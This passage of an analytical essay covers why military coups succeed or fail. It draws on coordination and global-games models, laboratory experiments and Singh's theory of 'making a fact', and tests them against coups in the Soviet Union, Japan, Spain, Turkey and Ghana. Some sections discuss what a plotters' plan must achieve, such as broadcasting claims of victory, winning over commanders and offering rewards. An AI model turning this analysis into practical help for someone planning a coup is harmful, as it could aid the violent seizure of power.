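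Powell also compares countries where the motive for a coup was similar but only some had one. Soldiers removed Manuel Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 after he tried to abolish presidential term limits, and Mamadou Tandja of Niger in 2010 after he had abolished them. Nicaragua abolished its term limits within six months of Zelaya's removal, and Chad and Algeria had abolished theirs before Tandja's removal, but none of the three had a coup. Powell argues that the difference was whether officers could organise one.

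In an extreme case, Mobutu Sese Seko had by 1980 built one of the world's most elaborate coup-proofing systems in Zaire, with so many separate guards, brigades and intelligence services that plotters would have had to win over several at once. According to Powell, this deterred anyone who might have attempted a coup. If so, these defenses did not lower the worldwide success rate, because they produced no failed attempts.

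### Plots that nobody launched

To measure the selection effect directly, we would need to know how many plots never became attempts and how good those plots were. Plotters may abandon a plan because they lose their nerve or fail to recruit a vital commander. An accomplice may betray them, or the security services may arrest them first. Governments usually announce arrests, but officers who drop a plan have good reason never to mention it.

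The Cline Center describes the 281 conspiracies on its list as thwarted, meaning that somebody stopped them, so the list mostly leaves out abandoned plots. In the example of the 600 plots, plotters launched one in three. If the real share were the same, the Cline Center's 880 launched coups would imply another 1,760 plots that were never launched, more than six times the number of conspiracies on record. The data neither support nor rule out this figure.

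Even the data on thwarted plots are uncertain. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, call the Center for Systemic Peace's list of successful coups comprehensive and its coverage of failed attempts good, but its coverage of plots more questionable. They separate plots that officials reported foiling from plots that officials only alleged. Powell adds that whatever exposes a plot may have little to do with whether it would have succeeded. For example, an excellent plan can fail because one conspirator tells a relative about it.

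Still, early exposure probably removes bad planners more often than good ones, because planning a coup includes keeping it secret, choosing reliable accomplices and judging how many people to tell. The most careless plotters may be in prison before their plots count as attempts, which weakens the assumption that people who launch coups are ordinary planners.

### Overconfident and cornered plotters

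Plotters act on their own estimate of their chances, which may be far from the truth. Suppose that everyone in the original example overestimates his chances by 0.1. Plots with a true chance as low as 0.3 now go ahead, so plotters launch 300 of the 600 and about 135 succeed, a rate of 45%. If better planning also raises every plot's true chance by 0.1, they launch 400 and 200 succeed. The success rate is then 50%, as in the original example, even though the plotters plan better, overestimate their chances and make twice as many attempts.

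Even if plotters' estimates are right on average, some will guess too high and others too low. Those who guess too high are more likely to launch a coup, so a disproportionate number of those who try will have overestimated their chances. All 13 coup attempts in Venezuela failed, which would be unlikely if the plotters had correctly seen an even chance each time. They may have kept misjudging their chances, or been willing to act on poor ones.

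Some plotters knowingly accept poor odds because doing nothing is dangerous too. If they expect to lose D by staying loyal, perhaps because the ruler is about to arrest them, they will compare a coup with that loss instead of with a quiet life. The launch threshold becomes

(C − D) / (B + C)

Suppose B and C are equal, and an officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the ruler will soon punish him as severely as a failed plotter. His threshold drops from 50% to 20%. If he is certain he will be punished, any chance of success is worth taking. Capozza reaches the related conclusion that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. A plausible reason is that staying loyal no longer keeps officers safe when any of them might be punished next.

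Zhu's example of a coup for self-preservation is Idi Amin's in Uganda in 1971, when President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. Powell mentions the 2008 coup in Mauritania, which followed the dismissal of the heads of every branch of the armed forces. Both coups succeeded, which is less surprising than the low threshold might suggest, because rulers have most reason to purge the officers who could overthrow them. These officers may have little time to plan, but they are often in an excellent position to carry out a coup.

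Coups like these could be better evidence about rough plans than the overall success rate, since officers who must act within days can't wait until their plan is good. A researcher could identify some of these coups from accounts published afterwards. But the sample would still leave out threatened officers who accepted dismissal, and Powell notes that forced resignations in an army rarely reach the international press unless a coup follows.

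## How does a coup work as a coordination game?

Game theorists have extended the example of the two garrison commanders to large groups. With the larger version, they can work out which regimes fall and which survive, and so what the plotters' plan has to achieve.

### When both outcomes are possible

Suppose many officers must decide at the same moment whether to join a coup. Call the share who join A, so A is 0.4 if 40% of them do. Regime strength, written θ (theta), is the share who must join for the regime to fall. The coup therefore succeeds if

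A ≥ θ

An officer who joins a successful coup gains b, and one who joins a failed coup loses k. An officer who stays out neither gains nor loses anything. Baker and colleagues use this version of the model and note that its participants could also be politicians or ordinary citizens.

The regime's strength can lie in three ranges:

- If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins. Perhaps its guards have already gone home.
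- If θ is above 1, the regime survives even if every officer joins, perhaps because a foreign army protects it.
- If θ is anywhere in between, the regime falls only if enough officers join.

As with the two colonels, a regime with a strength of 0.6 falls if every officer expects the others to join and survives if they all expect the others to stay out. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no officer would do better by changing only his own choice. The model can't yet predict which will occur.

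Assuming that officers lose nothing by staying out is a simplification, because successful plotters may punish those who stayed loyal. If the punishment is a loss of d, joining a winning coup leaves an officer b + d better off than staying out, so b + d can replace b. Fear of punishment therefore helps the plotters in the same way as a larger reward.

### How private information leads to one outcome

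Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that a little uncertainty can remove this ambiguity. They studied "global games" with two players and two choices, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private view of the payoffs. As the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero, reasoning about what the other player could sensibly do leaves only one outcome, called the "risk-dominant" one. In a symmetrical game like the two colonels', this is the outcome in which each player chooses as he would if he thought the other equally likely to make either choice.

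Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to speculative attacks on currencies in 1998. A currency attack resembles a coup in that a trader profits from joining only if enough others join too. Their work led to a large applied literature, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Suppose each officer has an estimate of θ that is nearly right, but doesn't know the others' estimates. Let b and k both equal 1, so an officer joins if he thinks the coup has at least an even chance of succeeding.

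Officers whose estimates are clearly below 0 will join whatever the others do. An officer whose estimate is 0.1 will join too if he expects everyone with a lower estimate to join. He doesn't know how his estimate compares with the others', so he thinks the share of officers with lower estimates is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The coup needs about 10% to join, so he puts its chance of success at about 90% at least. An officer whose estimate is 0.2 can work this out, and he joins because he puts the chance at about 80%. The same reasoning continues up to an estimate of 0.5, where the chance has fallen to one half.

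The reasoning also works downwards. Officers with estimates clearly above 1 stay out. An officer with an estimate of 0.9 then sees at most about a 10% chance of success and also stays out. The same then applies to an officer at 0.8, and so on down to 0.5. Because both chains of reasoning end at 0.5, the only possible pattern is that officers with estimates below 0.5 join and those with estimates above it stay out.

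For other values of b and k, call the cutoff θ*. An officer whose estimate is exactly θ* thinks the coup has a 1 − θ* chance of success, and he must be indifferent between joining and staying out:

(1 − θ*)b = θ*k

Solving for the cutoff gives θ* = b / (b + k). If k is 1, this becomes

θ* = b / (1 + b)

The regime falls if its strength is at or below this cutoff. As the errors in the officers' estimates shrink toward zero, almost all of them join against a regime below the cutoff and almost none join against one above it.

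| Gain from joining a successful coup (b), with k = 1 | Lowest chance at which an officer joins | Cutoff | Regime of strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 | Survives |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | Survives |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | Falls |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | Falls |
| 9 | 10% | 0.90 | Falls |

When b rises from 1 to 3, the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.75, so a regime of strength 0.6 now falls, even though neither side has gained soldiers or weapons. Cutting k from 1 to one third would have the same effect, because only the ratio of b to k matters. The lowest acceptable chance in the table is the launch threshold applied to the people the plotters hope will join them.

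### What a plan can change

A regime with a strength of 0 or less will fall to anyone who challenges it, so the plan makes no difference. If the strength is above 1, a coup will fail even if the plotters persuade every undecided officer. To succeed, they would have to reduce the strength itself, for example by getting the foreign army to leave.

Plans matter in the middle range, where plotters can either lower θ or raise the cutoff. Disarming a loyal battalion lowers θ. Plotters can raise the cutoff by offering promotions, which raises b, or by promising that nobody will be punished for following orders, which may lower k. The supply of promotions is limited, since a plotter can offer the defence ministry to only one colonel.

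A near-optimal plan is better than an adequate one because plotters don't know the regime's exact strength when they plan. If everyone knew it was 0.6, raising b from 1 to 3 would turn certain failure into certain success, and raising it further to 9 would add nothing. Suppose instead that the plotters' estimate of the regime's strength is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the officers will be able to judge it accurately on the day. The chance of success is then 31% if b is 1, 77% if b is 3 and 93% if b is 9.

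The coordination model explains how a plan can succeed without defeating the army. Better plans still have an advantage over adequate ones, because they also succeed against regimes that turn out to be stronger than expected. The size of this advantage depends on how uncertain the plotters are and how many regimes are in the middle range.

### Fitting the model to real coups

Baker and colleagues tried to estimate the model from the Cline Center's data on about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. They treat each country-year as a separate game with two stages. In the first stage, potential participants see b, the average amount they would gain from a successful coup. If b is zero or less, there is no coup. If b is positive, an attempt takes place, and in the second stage people decide whether to join. The regime's strength then determines whether the attempt succeeds.

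The main difficulty is that nobody observes b or θ directly. A coup may fail because the regime was strong or because the coup's potential supporters had little to gain. To separate the two, Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing, which is measured, affects the regime's strength but not the benefits of overthrowing it, an assumption known as an exclusion restriction.

This assumption is open to question because an officer who seizes the presidency also inherits the rival guards and divided army that protected his predecessor. When Baker and colleagues let coup-proofing affect benefits as well, they found no clear effect, and their other estimates barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but without the restriction, separating benefits from strength depends more on the exact mathematical form they chose.

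The full dataset has 10,764 country-years, but the main estimates use only the 5,076 with enough information on economies and political institutions. Of these, 398 had a coup. All 5,076 help to estimate the benefits, and the results are fairly clear. Potential participants appear to gain less from a coup when the country is richer, growing faster or more democratic, or when the regime has lasted longer, and to gain more when there are protests.

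Only the 398 country-years with coups provide evidence about regime strength, and the estimates are much less precise. The preferred version uses only coup-proofing and population growth to predict strength. Coup-proofing goes with weaker regimes and, for no obvious reason, population growth goes with stronger ones. The estimates are therefore weakest on what lets a regime survive once a coup has begun, which is the question that matters most to plotters.

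Baker and colleagues also used the fitted model to ask how history might have differed. Besides making every country more democratic, they simulated one-standard-deviation increases in coup-proofing and in the reliability of information:

| Simulated change | Coups | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 398 | 225 | 173 |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 198 | 200 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 225 | 173 |

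The number of coups stays at 398 because neither coup-proofing nor better information affects benefits. More coups succeed under coup-proofing because it is linked with weaker regimes. Better information mainly reduces mistakes, so the number of coups that fail despite very broad participation drops from three to about one.

In the simplest version of the model, regime strength has an estimated mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1. If this estimate is right, about 34% of the regimes that faced coups would have fallen regardless, 27% could not have fallen, and 38% were in the middle range, where a plan can change the outcome. Roughly three quarters of the successful coups would have been against regimes that would have fallen without any help from undecided officers.

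Those figures depend almost entirely on Baker and colleagues' assumption that the standard deviation is 1. θ already has a scale, because it is the share of participants needed to bring down the regime, but they describe the assumption as a way of fixing the scale, like choosing a unit of measurement. If the standard deviation were 0.5 and the success rate stayed the same, about two thirds of regimes would be in the middle range. The coup record, as they use it, can't show how often planning could have made the difference.

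### When a public signal is worth more than extra force

If each officer privately knew almost exactly how strong the regime was, a broadcast that it was crumbling would change very little. Real officers usually know much less. The less accurate their private estimates are, the more they rely on what everyone has heard, and each knows that the others are doing the same.

The general model measures this effect. Let z be the strength that everyone expects from shared information, and let σ (sigma) be the typical error in an officer's private estimate, measured in units where the standard deviation of regime strength is 1. If b and k both equal 1, the equation that Baker and colleagues use for the cutoff reduces to

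σ(θ* − z) = q(θ*)

Here q(θ*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share θ* of the area under the curve to its left. If z is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 whatever σ is. Now suppose a broadcast lowers z to 0.4 without changing the regime's true strength.

| Typical error in private estimates (σ) | Cutoff before the broadcast | Cutoff after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
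| 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A regime of strength 0.6 survives the broadcast when σ is 0.1 or 1.02 and falls when σ is 1.75. If the plotters had instead secretly disabled enough loyal troops to lower the regime's true strength by 0.1, it would have barely fallen in all three cases. A public change in expectations helps the plotters more than an equal secret change in force only if σ is above about 1.27. They may still prefer the broadcast when σ is lower, because a few men can seize a radio station, while disabling a tenth of an army takes far more men.

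Baker and colleagues' estimates of σ fall on both sides of that line. Their simplest estimate is 1.02. When they add information about countries, they report typical values of about 1.75, but the coefficients they publish for their preferred version imply lower values, rising from roughly 0.6 in 1950 to 1.4 in 2021.

The data behind these estimates are also limited. Nobody recorded how many people joined each coup, so Baker and colleagues assume that less than 10% of potential participants joined the events labelled conspiratorial and more than 90% joined those labelled popular. Large errors in private estimates should sometimes produce small coups that succeed and large ones that fail. But the Cline Center's coding excludes successful conspiracies, and the main sample contains only three failed popular coups. Using cutoffs of 5% and 95% instead of 10% and 90% generally raises the estimate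 of σ.

If σ were above about 2.5, the argument for a single cutoff could fail. The officers' private information would be so poor that they might coordinate mainly on what they had all heard, and more than one outcome could again be self-fulfilling. More precise public information can have the same effect, because it also makes officers rely less on their own estimates. A broadcast could then move the army from one outcome to the other without much changing anyone's view of the regime's strength.

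### Loyalists and powerful commanders

The simple model treats all officers as identical, but some want the president gone and others owe him their careers. It also counts anyone who stays out as helping the regime, but in many coups the plotters need undecided officers only to stay in barracks, not to join them.

Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, deal with part of this by dividing people into opponents and adherents of the regime. Opponents choose whether to rebel, and adherents choose whether to defend the regime or desert it. The regime survives if

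structural capacity + λE > R

where E is the share of adherents who defend it, R is the share of opponents who rebel, and λ (lambda) measures how much the adherents matter compared with the opponents. Structural capacity covers everything else that keeps the regime in place, such as economic conditions.

Suppose structural capacity is 0.1 and λ is 0.8. If all the adherents defend the regime, 90% of opponents must rebel to bring it down. If half the adherents desert, 50% is enough, and if they all desert, 10% is enough. The regime's strength therefore depends partly on what its supporters expect. An adherent who thinks the coup will succeed has a reason to desert, and each desertion makes it easier for the coup to succeed.

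In this version, public information matters even more than in models with one group. Tyson and Smith find that a public signal affects the behaviour of both groups equally, even if adherents have much better private information. A well-informed general may know that a broadcast is exaggerated, but he still has to consider how less informed people will react to it. They conclude that a ruler can't secure his supporters just by telling them privately that the regime is strong, and that he has to convince his opponents too.

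Another objection is that arms and command matter more than numbers. A commander with forty tanks near the palace matters more than a thousand military clerks, and most soldiers follow orders rather than choosing for themselves. One reply is to treat units as the participants and weight each by its fighting power, so that A becomes the share of usable force that joins.

This also gives the plotters' position a place in the model. Suppose the plotters already control a share s of the force. They then need the rest of the army to supply

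(θ − s) / (1 − s)

of its own strength. For a regime with θ = 0.6, a lieutenant who controls 1% of the force needs almost 60% of the rest to join him. A general who controls 40% needs only a third. If b and k both equal 1, the cutoff is 0.5, so the general wins and the lieutenant loses, even if they offer the same rewards and broadcast the same announcement. A commander with 60% of the force doesn't need anyone else.

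Weighting is only a partial answer, because the mathematics assumes that no single participant can decide the outcome. If one guard commander can save or doom the president by himself, winning him over may depend on private bargaining, and the cutoff for a large group will be little help in predicting what he does.

Officers may also differ in what they have to gain. Suppose b is 3 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, with k equal to 1 for everyone. If each officer treated every level of participation as equally likely, the first half would join against a regime of strength 0.6 and the second half would not. With only 50% participation, the coup would fail. Fully strategic officers would also consider how the others' different incentives would affect turnout, which could lead them to a different choice. Experiments can test which kind of reasoning people use.

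### Laboratory tests

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups whose members all had the same information with groups whose members had private information. The theory makes its firm prediction for private information, and the cutoffs in those groups were closer to it. People with shared information were more willing to risk acting together for a higher payoff, but the differences in behaviour were small.

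This supports the basic idea of a cutoff and suggests that the cutoff may be useful even when officers share most of what they know. It offers less support for the theory's explanation of the cutoff, in which private information makes the crucial difference.

*Information quality and regime change* (Helland, Iachan and colleagues, 2021) tested a game much closer to the model of a coup. It put 160 students into groups of ten. Each student could keep 20 units of experimental money or attack. An attack paid Y units if enough of the group attacked and nothing otherwise, where Y was a random number between 0 and 100. A higher Y also meant a weaker regime, so fewer attackers were needed. When Y was 50, five of the ten had to attack. Each student saw a private estimate of Y, which could be off by up to 10 in half of the groups and by up to 20 in the others.

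About nine in ten students behaved as if they had a cutoff, attacking when their estimate was above it. The average cutoffs were within about five points of the predicted ones, but less accurate information had the opposite of its predicted effect.

| Largest error in private estimates | Predicted cutoff | Average cutoff in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.4 | 37.1 |
| 20 | 37.8 | 42.8 |

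Helland and colleagues chose payoffs for which the theory predicts that worse information makes people attack more readily, but it made them more cautious. With only eight groups of each kind, the evidence for a reversal is suggestive (p = 0.08), while the evidence that the gap differs from the predicted one is stronger (p = 0.03). The cutoffs in the two kinds of group moved somewhat closer together over later rounds, but people in a real coup rarely get to practice repeatedly. Helland and colleagues note that Szkup and Trevino also found a reversal in a two-player game.

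To explain the result, Helland and colleagues suggest that most people reason only a step or two ahead. A level-1 player responds to what he imagines naive players would do, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players. Helland and colleagues classify 22% of the students as level 1, 56% as level 2 and 22% as following the full theory. The explanation fits the reversal, but it assumes that naive players always attack and that everyone dislikes risk. Even then, in the fitted model, 94% of decisions are noisy versions of what a player's type would choose, so the classification is loose.

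If the result carries over to coups, cutting telephone lines could discourage undecided officers from joining. That would hurt plotters who need active support, though it might help those who only need the army to stay in barracks. The result is also a reason to treat Baker and colleagues' simulation of better information with caution, because they modeled people as responding to noise the way the theory predicts.

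The theory predicts less well when players differ, as officers do. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, reports that it predicted a high proportion of choices correctly when players were identical but gave "poor guidance" when they differed, and even got the direction of some effects wrong. The best predictor in the games with unequal players was a simpler rule, that people act as if every level of participation were equally likely.

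For identical players, that rule gives exactly the cutoff b / (1 + b), so the numerical examples don't depend on officers reasoning through many steps. When officers differ, only some of them may join, as in the coup that gets 50% support and needs 60%. Plotters who follow the rule would do best to find out which officers are close to joining and improve the offer to them, since better terms for officers who would join anyway don't add support.

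## Do plotters win by making others believe they have already won?

Singh thinks they usually do, provided that undecided officers believe the claim and each knows the others have heard it. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's Coup Failed*, an interview about a failed uprising in Venezuela, he advises coup leaders to address their first broadcast to military commanders, not the public. The broadcast also shouldn't sound like a plea, because a leader who says he could win with the army's help admits that he doesn't have it. Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute quotes Singh as recommending "We've already won" instead.

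### Battles, elections and coordination games

If coups are battles, plotters should attack by surprise, perhaps at night or on a holiday, and their popularity hardly matters because few civilians will face tanks. Akcan (2018), in *The Dynamics of Successful and Failed Coup Attempts*, a master's thesis on Turkey, adds that control of communications has little value on this view. But Luttwak, the view's best-known proponent, called control of the media the plotters' "most important weapon" in his handbook, as quoted by Eschenauer-Engler (2023) in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*.

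Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. He rejects the view that coups are like battles, which the side with more force should win, and the view that they are like elections, in which a popular government should survive even when it has fewer troops.

| Account | What decides the outcome | What a broadcast does | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | Force and tactical skill | Disrupts the defence | The stronger side gives up |
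| Election | Support for each side's cause | Wins people over | Unpopular plotters overthrow a popular government |
| Coordination game | What officers expect of one another | Tells each officer what the others have heard | Officers fight for a side they expect to lose |

Plotters have a reason to seize the radio station under all three accounts, so the fact that they often do is weak evidence for any of them. The last column is more useful, though few coups provide such a clean test.

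Singh's formal version uses the battle of the sexes, a standard game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose a loyal colonel values a united army under the president at 3, a united army under the plotters at 2, and a split army, which could mean civil war, at 0. If q is the chance that the other garrison joins the coup, joining is worth 2q to him and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − q), so he joins if q is above 60%. If he valued a united army under the president at 18 instead of 3, he would join only if q were above 90%.

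So an officer's politics can still matter in a coordination game, because they affect how hard he is to persuade. If the colonel would rather fight a civil war than serve the plotters, no broadcast will persuade him. Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed Singh's book, objects that the theory assumes both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs.

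### Making a fact

Singh calls the plotters' central task "making a fact". The plotters claim that the whole army is behind them and that resistance would be futile. Officers who believe this stop resisting or help suppress those who still do, which makes the claim true.

As with the two colonels, each officer also has to know that the others have heard the claim. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) reproduces an interview in which Singh says that an officer choosing a side mainly wants to avoid a civil war.

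Hours after the Libyan coup of 1969 began, its leaders announced on the radio that the armed forces had taken control. Eschenauer-Engler recounts that they were in fact a group of junior officers under a little-known captain, Muammar al-Gaddafi. The coup succeeded, which fits Singh's theory well, but the case doesn't show how many officers gave way because of the announcement, or whether the monarchy would have fallen without it.

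Anyone who captures a microphone can claim to have won, so officers have reason to look for signs that weak plotters can't easily fake. Singh told the radio programme On the Media that a general who shows his face is more convincing because people assume he wouldn't take the risk unless he expected to succeed.

Suppose officers think the plotters are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong groups put a senior commander on screen 80% of the time and weak groups 20% of the time, and both otherwise issue an anonymous statement. An officer who sees the commander should raise his estimate that the plotters are strong from 50% to 80%, and one who hears an anonymous statement should lower it to 20%. Plotters with nobody convincing to put on air might do better not to broadcast at all, unless officers who see through the bluff expect their colleagues to believe it.

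Seizing buildings can serve the same purpose as broadcasts. Singh argues in the same radio interview that a parliament building has no tactical value, but that occupying it is like taking down the other side's flag and raising your own. Holding the airport shows who controls the country's link to the outside world.

### Singh's evidence

Singh combined his dataset with 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. His evidence on broadcasting comes from his case studies, which cover seven events in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and the Soviet coup of 1991. Eschenauer-Engler notes that Singh lacked the data to test the effect of the media statistically, so we can't use his dataset to estimate how much more often plotters win when they control a station.

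Singh's statistical argument instead depends on two patterns. Coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and how a country's past coups turned out helps predict whether the next will succeed. He thinks both patterns work through expectations, because officers find a general's claim to have won more believable than a junior officer's, and they take a new coup more seriously if earlier ones worked.

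Sutton replies that higher rank may simply bring more hard power, which would fit the battle account just as well. The Strategy Bridge also questions the second pattern, since officers could easily blame past failures on incompetent plotters and give a respected new leader a fair hearing. Singh's models allow for stable differences between countries, so a permanently weak army or strong government is not an obvious alternative explanation. But conditions that last a decade or two could still produce a run of similar outcomes, even if expectations played no part.

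The interviews provide more direct evidence. Besides playing down their politics, the officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause or to fire on fellow soldiers. He uses this to explain why most coups cause few casualties, since the losing side has little reason to fight once officers think they know who will win. He also told On the Media that strong plotters tend to win quickly and almost silently, while weak ones need violence to compensate.

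If he is right about this, counting casualties won't distinguish his theory from the battle account, because a hopelessly outnumbered garrison would surrender without a shot under either theory. It would be stronger evidence for his theory if officers with a real chance of winning a fight gave up because they wrongly thought everyone else had changed sides.

The officers' accounts may also be misleading. They were explaining their choices years later, and "I wanted to protect my men" is a more respectable reason than ambition or a grudge. Singh also could not interview anyone the winners had executed, and those people may have been the most committed. Still, if officers had mostly chosen by conviction, we might expect more of them to say so, particularly those whose side had won.

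One of the Ghanaian cases fits the theory less well than Singh suggests. In 1967, plotters against the ruling military council gained control of the messaging and created what he calls a "fog of coup", which discouraged senior officers from opposing them. Then middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested them. The Strategy Bridge concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. At the least, the broadcast gained the plotters some time, but they could not stop the first officers who resisted.

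Orbach objects to the book's reliance on Ghana, which supplies seven of its eight case studies. This matters more if Singh is right that past coups shape expectations. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, counts ten coups or attempts in Ghana during the period the book covers. Officers there had plenty of practice in watching for the likely winner and knew their colleagues were watching too. Anderson thinks countries where bloodless coups are normal need a different analysis from a country like Chile, where the coup against Salvador Allende was a complete break with the past.

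Orbach also asks why the dataset starts in 1950. That date leaves out coups in interwar Europe and warlord-era China, as well as several attempts in Japan, and gives Africa and Latin America a disproportionate share of the cases. Powell and Thyne's count starts in the same year, so it has the same gap.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The Soviet coup attempt should be the hardest case for Singh to explain. He expects coups from the top of the army to succeed most often, and this one failed even though, according to The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported it. The failure is even harder to explain if coups are battles that the stronger side wins, because the plotters had much more force than their opponents around Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic.

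According to Orbach's summary of Singh's explanation, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old generals without support, and that soldiers and officers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their own troops would disobey, so they cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

In this account, it was Yeltsin who made others believe he had already won, and the people he most needed to convince were the plotters. This is good evidence that superior force is not enough, even with the support of the most senior commanders. It is weaker evidence against the election account, because Yeltsin was also trying to win over the public, and real support for him may be partly why the plotters feared disobedience.

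It also matters whether the plotters were right to fear that their troops would refuse to attack. They never gave the order, so nobody can be sure. If the troops would have obeyed, Yeltsin defeated a stronger army by spreading rumours. If they would have refused, the plotters mostly learned something true from the rumours, and the coup failed because its leaders had never made sure their own men would obey them.

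### Japan in 1936 and Spain in 1981

On 26 February 1936, a group made up mostly of lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo. They assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the area. Orbach thinks they did fairly well at first. The army's leaders were divided, those who favoured the coup were better placed than those who opposed it, and some undecided officers were beginning to think the rebels would win.

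Then the emperor ordered his generals to put the rising down. He said that if they didn't act, he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine and claimed only to be saving him from treacherous advisers, so nobody with influence could support them any longer. Defeating them took three more days because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

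Orbach uses the case to dispute Singh's conclusions that ideology doesn't affect how coups end and that civilians matter only if they can strongly influence officers. The first objection is a good one. Officers gave up on the coup because of what they believed about the emperor and knew other officers believed too. Their shared ideology therefore determined whose word would settle everyone's expectations.

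This is a fairly small change to Singh's theory, since he could accept that an emperor's order coordinates an army better than a captain's. The emperor and his courtiers also influenced events through the generals, so they arguably fall within Singh's exception for civilians. Other Japanese cases support him more directly. The Cherry Blossom Society, a group of middle-ranking officers, called off two planned coups when senior generals withdrew their support or were about to resist.

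King Juan Carlos of Spain had a similar effect in 1981 when he appeared on television in military uniform, wearing all his medals, to oppose a coup. Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. In both countries, the plotters had failed to secure the one person whose public opposition could undo their claim to have won. Even an excellent broadcast of their own might not have made up for that failure.

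### Turkey from 1960 to 2016

*Civil Military Relations in Turkey* (Esen, 2020) lists four times the Turkish armed forces toppled a civilian government, in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997, and three failed attempts, in 1962, 1963 and 2016. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) compares the 1960 coup with the three failures. In all four cases, junior or middle-ranking officers acted without the backing of the formal chain of command, so the lack of that backing can't explain why only the 1960 coup succeeded. Aslan explains the difference with the coordination game and finds significant support for it in the four cases.

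Comparing coups within one country holds more factors constant than comparing Turkey with Ghana would. But the first and last cases are more than half a century apart, and one success in four attempts is also roughly what we might see if low-ranking plotters had poor odds and got lucky once. A scholar who already knows who won can also easily describe the winners' signals as convincing and the losers' as confused.

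Turkey's 1960 coup is a problem for the election account. War on the Rocks' *Turkey and the Case of the Magical Vanishing Coup* describes the overthrown government as increasingly authoritarian but impressively popular at elections during its decade in power. The group that overthrew it was made up largely of colonels. But popularity at past elections may be a poor guide to how people will react on the day of a coup. Good Authority's reviewer admits making a similar mistake about Lesotho, using earlier opinion surveys to argue that another coup there was unlikely.

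On 15 July 2016, the Turkish plotters appeared to follow Singh's advice. They occupied the state broadcaster, TRT, and used it to announce that they had taken over, but the coup failed. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on broadcasting is a little dated, while Singh calls the attempt a textbook failure.

Singh has a reasonable case. The plotters made a newscaster read their statement in the name of a "Peace at Home Council", and no general came forward to take responsibility. They also left CNN Türk on the air. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to kill, spoke on the channel through a video call from a phone and urged people to gather in public squares and at airports. The Strategy Bridge points out that soldiers also took over CNN Türk, but Singh says they did so only after Erdoğan had spoken.

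Thousands of people answered his call, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. This is hard to reconcile with Singh's view that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup that would otherwise succeed. He could reply that this coup was already failing, or that the crowds mattered because they showed undecided officers that the plotters weren't in control, though crowds can also physically block a road. The violence that night fits his expectation better. The air force attacked targets in Ankara, whereas he recalls Turkey's earlier coups as bloodless, apart from about three deaths in 1960.

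This explanation could be stretched to fit any failed coup. Singh also attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's widely supported coup against President Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela to a garbled message. If we call the message good whenever plotters who hold a station win, and bad whenever they lose, no coup could count against the theory. A fair test would have researchers rate the broadcasts without knowing how the coups ended. The Turkish statement would probably still get a low rating, because anyone could have noticed before the coup failed that no plotter had shown his face or given his name.

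### When nobody controls every channel

Luttwak no longer thinks plotters can expect to gain much by seizing the radio station. In the preface to the 2016 edition of his handbook, *Coup D'État*, he writes that this is partly because even a very small country may now have a dozen broadcasters instead of one.

Suppose plotters need to silence every broadcasting station and have a 90% chance of silencing each one. If there are twelve stations and the chances are independent, they have only a 28% chance of silencing them all. Work that was good enough when there was a single transmitter would usually fail now. However, plotters may not need complete silence if they can keep the ruler and his best-known allies from reaching the stations still on the air.

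Even before the internet, plotters seldom had sole control of the airwaves. Eschenauer-Engler gives several examples. In Congo in 1970, rebels used a captured radio station to announce that President Marien Ngouabi had fallen. He reportedly led the troops who retook it, and the station then broadcast his victory. In Thailand in March 1977, plotters on the radio ordered army units to stay in their barracks, while members of the ruling junta went on air to show that they were still in charge. The coup failed within hours. In Panama in December 1969, supporters of the ruler, Omar Torrijos, responded to a coup with repeated radio appeals while he was abroad, and he came home to cheering crowds.

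Eschenauer-Engler also tests the role of the media statistically, which Singh couldn't do. The study covers 213 military coup attempts in autocracies between 1965 and 2010, of which 103 succeeded, and uses ratings of how hard each government tried to censor the media in the previous year. Where censorship was tighter, officers attempted fewer coups, and their attempts were less likely to succeed.

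Singh's remarks on the subject would suggest otherwise. He thought it would be useful to know whether plotters do better where the government has a monopoly on broadcasting, presumably because they could then capture the whole system at once. Eschenauer-Engler suggests instead that a government with experience of censorship is better at keeping or regaining control of information in a crisis. Both ideas can be true. A government might censor a dozen private stations, or own the only station but have little skill at controlling information, and the ratings measure censorship, not the number of stations.

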